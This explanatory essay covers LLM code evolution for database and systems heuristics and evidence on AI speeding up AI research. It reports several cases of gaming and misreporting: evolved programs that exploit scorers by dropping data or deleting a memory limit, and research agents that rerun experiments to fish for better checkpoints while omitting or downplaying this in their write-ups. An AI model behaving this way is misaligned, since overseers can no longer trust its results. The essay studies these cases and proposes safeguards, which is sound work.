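Database users can now have a language model process every row of a table, for example to classify film reviews. The model can reuse earlier work if a prompt begins with the same text as a previous one. Putting the film's description before the review and grouping the rows by film therefore reduces computation. A good order is hard to find because a table with n rows and m columns has n! × (m!)ⁿ possible orders, or 48 for three rows and two columns.

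The search started from GGR, the published method, and made it about three times as fast by avoiding repeated counting and slow library calls. It did not find noticeably better orders. The scorer had encouraged this outcome:

score = 0.5 × share of text reused + 0.5 × 1/(1 + running time)

If the time is measured in seconds, cutting it from 3 to 1 raises the score by 0.125, as much as reusing an extra 25 per cent of the text. The result is useful engineering, but most of it is a better implementation of a human idea.

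#### Transaction scheduling

Database transactions that need the same data have to wait for each other, so their order affects how long a batch takes. In the online version of this scheduling problem, the scheduler must work quickly and can't revise its choices. OpenEvolve arrived at Shortest Makespan First, the best published method, but did not improve on it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data included the paper in which they introduced the method.

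In the offline version, the scheduler can rearrange the whole batch. The evolved program sorts transactions by how much they write, tries each one in every position, and then swaps pairs. This combines a constructive heuristic with textbook improvement moves, and the program is allowed far more computation than Shortest Makespan First. For 500 transactions, one pass through every position evaluates 250,000 complete schedules, while Shortest Makespan First, with eight candidates at each step, evaluates about 4,000 additions to a schedule. A hand-written improvement heuristic with the same freedom would have been a fairer baseline.

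### The same problems at equal budgets

Different students ran the October case studies with very different settings. In December the team published a more systematic comparison, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It covers ten problems, two language models (GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and three systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, which has the model reflect in writing on detailed feedback. The team ran each combination three times, with 100 iterations per run.

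Some of the best results improved. ShinkaEvolve found an expert-placement program that ran in 1.5 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as the AI lab's code. But the gain for spot instances in several regions fell from 26 to 17 per cent.

The averages over three runs are more sober. The best of the six combinations beat the human baseline on eight of the ten problems, but choosing the best of six after the fact brings in the winner's curse. OpenEvolve with GPT-5, taken on its own, beat the baseline on six, tied on one and lost on three. For spot instances in a single region, the average costs were:

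| Method | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 99.1 | 95.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 107.2 | 105.0 |
| OpenEvolve | 112.7 | 107.4 |
| Uniform Progress (human baseline) | 101.7 | 101.7 |

Only GEPA beat the human policy. OpenEvolve, which had produced the 7 per cent gain in October, did worse than the human policy with both models, though this time it had 100 iterations instead of 400. On another problem, planning cheap data transfers between clouds, the human method beat all six combinations.

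Cheng and colleagues also argue that language models can apply techniques from distant fields. One expert-placement program decided how many copies each expert should have using Hamilton's method, an eighteenth-century procedure for dividing US congressional seats among the states. A systems specialist might have missed this connection. But in one experiment, the search found Hamilton's method only after the researchers saw that progress had stalled and added a hint about proportional allocation.

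### Which systems problems suit the method

Cheng and colleagues expect code evolution to work best on changes confined to a small part of a system, such as a scheduler or a cache. Protocols that require coordinated changes on many machines are much harder. It must also be easy to tell which of two programs is better and whether both are correct. This is easy for a load balancer, because anyone can measure the balance and check that every request reached a server. Checking an arbitrary rewrite of a database query is hard, because no general procedure can decide whether two queries always give the same answer.

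The last condition is that evaluating a candidate takes little compute. One of the October experiments was on compressing a language model, and every candidate required compressing and testing the whole model. The search took 12 hours and did little more than tune the settings of a hand-written rule. Cheng and colleagues also expect little benefit where an existing solver, such as one for integer programming, can handle the problem directly.

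Many systems papers fit these conditions. By the team's count, over a third of the papers at the main systems conferences have a performance-improving algorithm as their core contribution. This makes the field unusually well suited to code evolution, which probably succeeds more often there than it would in sciences where a laboratory test takes a month.

### Programs that exploit the scorer

Reward hacking occurs when a program raises its score without solving the problem. This is possible because a scorer measures something that normally goes along with a solution. A search that tries hundreds of candidates may well find such a program, and the loop will then keep it and build on it.

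Cheng and colleagues report an example from the cloud-transfer problem, which is to copy data from one region to several others at the lowest cost. The model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the paths. When the researchers let it rewrite the whole file, one program left out part of the data. The simulator charged for the data sent and evidently did not check that everything had arrived, so the cost appeared to fall by 90 per cent.

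Other cases were subtler. In a problem about assigning AI models to GPUs, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught and ignored the resulting error, and carried on with no limit. In expert placement, a program achieved excellent balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

Their main safeguard is to restrict what the model can edit. If it can only submit patches to a marked block, as in AlphaEvolve's usual mode, it can't delete a memory limit outside the block. The restriction also rules out some legitimate improvements, so they recommend starting with patches and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also advise scoring correctness separately from speed, adding tests designed to expose cheating, and reserving some workloads for a final check. SATLUTION's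 designers had to block similar shortcuts, but most engineers lack the independent answer checks available for SAT solvers.

Scores can also be misleading without any loophole if the scorer differs from the real system. The transaction simulator, for example, assumes that every operation takes the same time, so a schedule that is 34 per cent shorter in the simulator could gain much less on a real database. The running times for expert placement and SQL are more trustworthy because the team measured them directly. Training workloads can also be unrepresentative. In the spot-instance problem, policies evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on other patterns, much as the bin-packing rules did on unfamiliar item sizes.

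Ahmed and Bejda, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, also warn in *Why AI code optimization needs production-grounded benchmarks* that an agent given the wrong benchmark will find real speed-ups in code that hardly matters. Their system builds its benchmarks from measurements of where live programs spend their time and from samples of real calls.

### Evolving a cheap scorer alongside the program

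More accurate scorers tend to be slower. Cheng and colleagues suggest scoring programs in stages, as AlphaEvolve can, starting with a rough cost model and ending with the real system. They also suggest using code evolution to improve the simulators used for scoring.

*Janus* (August 2026) turns the second suggestion into a search method. Language models evolve solutions to the problem alongside proxy scorers, which are programs that predict with little computation how well a solution will do. Janus regularly runs some solutions through the real scorer and uses the results to correct the proxies. It keeps several proxies for different regions of the search space, because one that is accurate for early, simple programs may be useless for later ones. It uses some of its limited real evaluations to test the most promising solutions and others to test less familiar ones.

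Across five fields, Janus achieved better final results than a matched system that evolved only solutions. It also reached that system's final improvement with 59.1 per cent fewer real evaluations. For the chip-design problem that Ye and colleagues studied, the same reduction would cut a run of 100 evaluations from more than 33 hours to about 14 hours, plus the time to create and run the proxies.

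This could make code evolution practical for problems that now take too many resources. But an evolved proxy gives the search another scorer to exploit, and Janus is designed to run fewer of the real evaluations that would expose this. People still have to supply the real scorer. If it leaves out something that matters, as the cloud-transfer simulator did, a well-calibrated proxy will leave it out too.

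## What heuristic discovery says about automating research

Designing heuristics is a kind of research, so some people see the results on packing, routing and satisfiability as a sign of what AI could do elsewhere. They argue that language models can design algorithms that compete with the work of experts, and that designing algorithms takes the same abilities as other research, such as having ideas, testing them and learning from failures. They conclude that language models should soon be able to do other research too.

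The second step is the weak one. The EoH-S searches wrote and tested about 2,000 packing rules in three hours on one desktop processor, or one every five or six seconds. People had already decided what counted as a good packing, which lists to test on and which function the model could change. Few researchers can find out within seconds whether an idea works, and most spend much of their time working out what the question is. Success at heuristic design is good evidence about tasks that are already fully formulated and can be scored automatically, quickly and with little computation, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

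### Research tasks with and without a score

The table sorts some research tasks by these properties. The times are rough.

| Task | Is the problem already formulated? | Is there an automatic score? | Time for one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a packing rule for a known stream of items | yes | yes | seconds |
| Write a program that estimates missing values in scientific data | yes | yes, if the true values are known for some cases | seconds |
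| Improve a simplified chip design | yes | yes | 20 minutes or more |
| Invent a better way to train a language model | mostly | yes, but it is noisy | hours on many processors |
| Find a material with a given property | mostly | only after a laboratory test | weeks |
| Explain why a trained model behaves as it does | only the question | no | days of expert reading |
| Decide which problem deserves the next three years | no | no | years |

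The division does not follow the boundaries between sciences. *EVIL Baseline* applies code evolution to three tasks in scientific data analysis: predicting when events will occur, estimating how often a system jumps between states, and filling gaps in a series of measurements. The evolved programs were competitive with leading neural networks and ran orders of magnitude faster. Each search took minutes and cost less than a dollar. A scientist with such a task could reasonably try code evolution before training a network, but would still have to decide what to measure and whether the estimated rates meant anything.

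Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has drafted a list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The group based the list on published work and brainstorming and calls it a first attempt, so the ratings are informed opinions. They are still useful because the effect of automation on research as a whole depends on how much of the work it covers.

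### How much a fast part speeds up the whole

Suppose AI makes a share s of a project k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s. So

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If AI does 30 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37, so a 100-day project takes 73 days. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 70 days.

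| Share of the work accelerated | Speed-up if it is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The matrix-multiplication kernel that AlphaEvolve improved for Google fits the first row, since it probably took up about 5 per cent of Gemini's training time. The faster version cut training time by 1 per cent, and even a kernel that took no time would have cut it by only about 5 per cent. The formula also applies to engineers' time. AlphaEvolve cut their work on such kernels from weeks to days, but kernels are only one of many things that people have to get right to produce a new model.

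The formula can overstate the speed-up because automation creates new work. If someone needs ten days to check the evolved code for loopholes and failures on unfamiliar data, the total rises from 73 days to 83 and the speed-up falls to 1.20.

It can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When experiments become easier to run, researchers may run far more of them and spend less time thinking about which to run. Economists often model this kind of substitution with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With a power of 0.3 for the accelerated work, making it ten times as productive raises output by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2.0 instead of 1.37. How far extra searching can replace human thought probably varies a lot between fields. In the packing work, for example, generating a thousand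 more rules would not have led anyone to notice that the test lists all came from one distribution.

### Measurements inside AI companies

The best data on AI's effect on research come from AI companies, where people have started to measure it directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

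According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a guess.

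Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. The evaluators' judgement deserves some weight because they saw the evidence and took no payment, but readers who have only the public part have good reason to keep the lower estimates in mind.

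If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, research has to improve algorithms more than twice as fast as before to double the rate of overall progress. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treating a model's capability as dependent on both its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If algorithms had contributed half of earlier progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

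Cotra's second step is that finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a Cobb–Douglas function that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of discovery requires nine times as much effective labour. Cotra uses a pace 2 to 3 times faster, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour. She thinks the true figure may now be around 10, since each improvement is harder to find than the last. Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff put it at about 12, though people often misjudge how much a tool has sped them up.

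The bottleneck formula leads to a similar conclusion without the assumption about substitution. For algorithmic research to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 60 to 67 per cent of the work, even if it cut the time for that work to zero. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for overall progress, the minimum is about 38 to 44 per cent. Either way, the gains could not come only from a few narrow jobs like kernel tuning.

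However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. If so, AI could be helping most with research whose results are easiest to score. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

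By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. Some parts of the work were being automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

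The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark and the October finding are compatible if AI had sped up many components but not yet the whole process, as the bottleneck formula would suggest. The situation may also have changed since October. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on an assessment, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement in the interview, which took place during a run of product launches.

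### When an agent has to do the whole project

Acceleration at a company comes from people and AI working together. Two groups tested what AI can do alone by giving agents a complete research project and comparing the results with what human researchers had achieved.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment at Epoch AI in which two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat.

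GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain after a similar running time. A more generous comparison puts its share at 35 per cent, but doesn't account for how much the method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

The task had a defined goal and an automatic score, so the lack of a score can't explain the failure. But each test was slow and noisy. Code evolution can test and discard hundreds of bad packing rules using almost no compute, whereas an agent with limited GPU time has to judge in advance which ideas are worth a training run.

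Both agents also exploited noise by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the better results, a deliberate use of the winner's curse. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol did not mention them. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, and a company that delegated such projects would need to do the same.

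SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data, but this helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but abandoned the attempt after several poor experiments. Neither fully solved the task. Implementing a known idea was therefore also an obstacle, at least in this experiment, which used a single human paper for comparison.

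In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score as well. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional GPU time to write a publishable paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

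The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only bug they could not get past was in the software that ran the agents. Of the eleven collaborators who predicted whether errors would stop the agents, nine said they would.

The agents did poor research. The authors rated the two resulting papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses close to those the authors had first considered, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. They then presented the negative results as findings. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

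The agents also got feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In code evolution, a low score removes a program from the search even if the model doesn't understand what was wrong with it, but a critical review helps only if someone can tell which criticism is fatal and is willing to start again.

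Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software, showed nearly all the same weaknesses, so they are less likely to come from a quirk of one model or tool. More capable models have come out since.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a larger uncertainty, which is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on well-specified targets. If nearly all of it is steady improvement, agents could accelerate AI enormously even if they still couldn't write a good paper about personas.

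### Proofs in place of scores

Code evolution is no longer the only way AI discovers algorithms. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify these ideas.

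A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a number of towns. Finding one is much easier than finding the shortest tour. Kruskal's 1956 method goes through the possible links from lowest to highest weight and takes each one that does not close a loop. Sorting the links takes slightly more than linear time, so doubling the number of links more than doubles the work. A 1995 algorithm takes linear time on average by making random choices. The new algorithm always takes linear time and is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, which settles a question that had been open for decades.

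No benchmark could have guided a search to this result. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published a deterministic method whose running time is proportional to the number of links times a slowly growing factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. A benchmark that measures running time would not distinguish such a method from a truly linear one, and would probably rank a simpler method above both. The new result adds a guarantee, which only a proof can establish.

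A proof can cover every network, including those nobody has tested. For example, many spanning-tree algorithms rely on the fact that, for any group of towns, some cheapest network connecting all the towns contains the cheapest cable leading out of the group. To see why, suppose a cheapest network leaves that cable out. Adding it closes a loop, which must cross the group's boundary a second time, over a cable that costs at least as much. Removing that second cable keeps every town connected, and the new network costs no more than the original.

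Unlike benchmark scores, a valid proof is therefore not subject to overfitting or the winner's curse. It doesn't use training instances, and a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as good as one found on the first.

Proofs give a search less guidance, though. A packing rule that wastes 2 per cent of the bins is a good starting point for finding one that wastes 1 per cent, but a proof with one false step proves nothing, and it may be impossible to tell how close it is to a correct proof. The model therefore has to supply more of the direction itself, which is probably why the approach became productive only with very capable models, while FunSearch found useful packing rules with a weak one.

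Somebody also has to check the proof, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did for the spanning-tree algorithm. In formal verification, the author writes the proof in a language that a small, trusted program can check line by line, as with Google DeepMind's formally verified quantum algorithms. Quantum algorithms suit this approach well because timing one on a large problem would require a quantum computer that nobody has built yet.

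A formal proof can be correct but establish the wrong statement. For example, a packing rule that gives every item its own bin provably never overfills a bin, but the aim is to use as few bins as possible. Writing a statement that captures the real aim is the same kind of work as designing a scorer, and can leave the same kind of loophole.

For most practical heuristics, proofs can't replace benchmarks. Best fit never needs more than 1.7 times the minimum number of bins, but that guarantee doesn't help a company predict how well best fit will perform on next week's orders. The spanning-tree result extends the research that AI can do without a numerical score to problems with an exact statement and a checkable answer, although people had posed this particular problem long ago.

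### Two readings of the evidence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory.

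The argument for such a short timeline is that faster research produces better models, which speed up the next round of research. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop this within the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also notes that one well-informed forecaster had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026.

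On this reading, the limits of code evolution in 2023 or 2025 are weak evidence of what its limits will be in 2027. FunSearch needed a program skeleton and a million samples, but by July 2026 an OpenAI system was beating the best human contestants on a heuristic problem it had never seen. AI research is also unusually exposed to automation because so many of its results are reported as benchmark scores.

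The weak point is that the forecast, Cotra's calculation and the extrapolations all rely on evidence from one company, Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm each other. Much of that evidence is also redacted. Diminishing returns also work against compounding. Cotra herself notes that as the easier improvements run out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress.

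The opposing view is that choosing and formulating problems remains the constraint. Several findings from the work on evolved heuristics support it. In the uncertainty inequality, people changed the family of allowed functions, which gained far more than changing the search method did. Experts using AlphaEvolve spent months refining what they asked for. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at judging evidence rather than at coding. If such work makes up a third of research and AI doesn't speed it up, research as a whole can never go more than three times as fast.

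This view also has a weakness, because the line it draws between what people and models can do keeps moving. Two years ago a sceptic could have said that people had to supply the skeleton, and in 2025 that they had to supply the literature search. The hypotheses in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were already similar to the experts' own first ideas. Formulating a problem may be one more skill that models acquire with scale and training, and no theorem rules this out.

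The two readings agree about a good deal of what comes next. Both predict more records on benchmark problems, more solved open problems and faster kernels, so further results of that kind won't settle the question. They differ on the following:

| Observation | If automation compounds | If formulation remains the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| New assessments of Anthropic's pace | the speed-up climbs well above 2 | it levels off |
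| Agents given open-ended questions from unpublished papers | the papers' authors start to accept the results | the engineering improves and the rejections continue |
| Evolved heuristics | systems notice a bad scorer or formulation and replace it | gains still come mostly after people reformulate |
| How researchers spend their time | they hand over whole projects | they spend more of it choosing problems and checking results |

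We should get an answer on the second row soonest, because Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A few acceptances would be strong evidence against a lasting barrier. Another round of rejections would count against the AI Futures Project's date but not rule it out, because AI could still take over the well-specified part of AI research first and use that work to build models that are better at the rest.

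Applying the bottleneck formula to the first row gives a rough estimate that AI must accelerate at least three quarters of the work to make algorithmic research four times as fast, and at least nine tenths to make it ten times as fast. If assessors with full access to a company's data ever measure a tenfold speed-up, then choosing problems, formulating them and judging the results can have taken up at most a tenth of the original work, unless AI has sped those up too.
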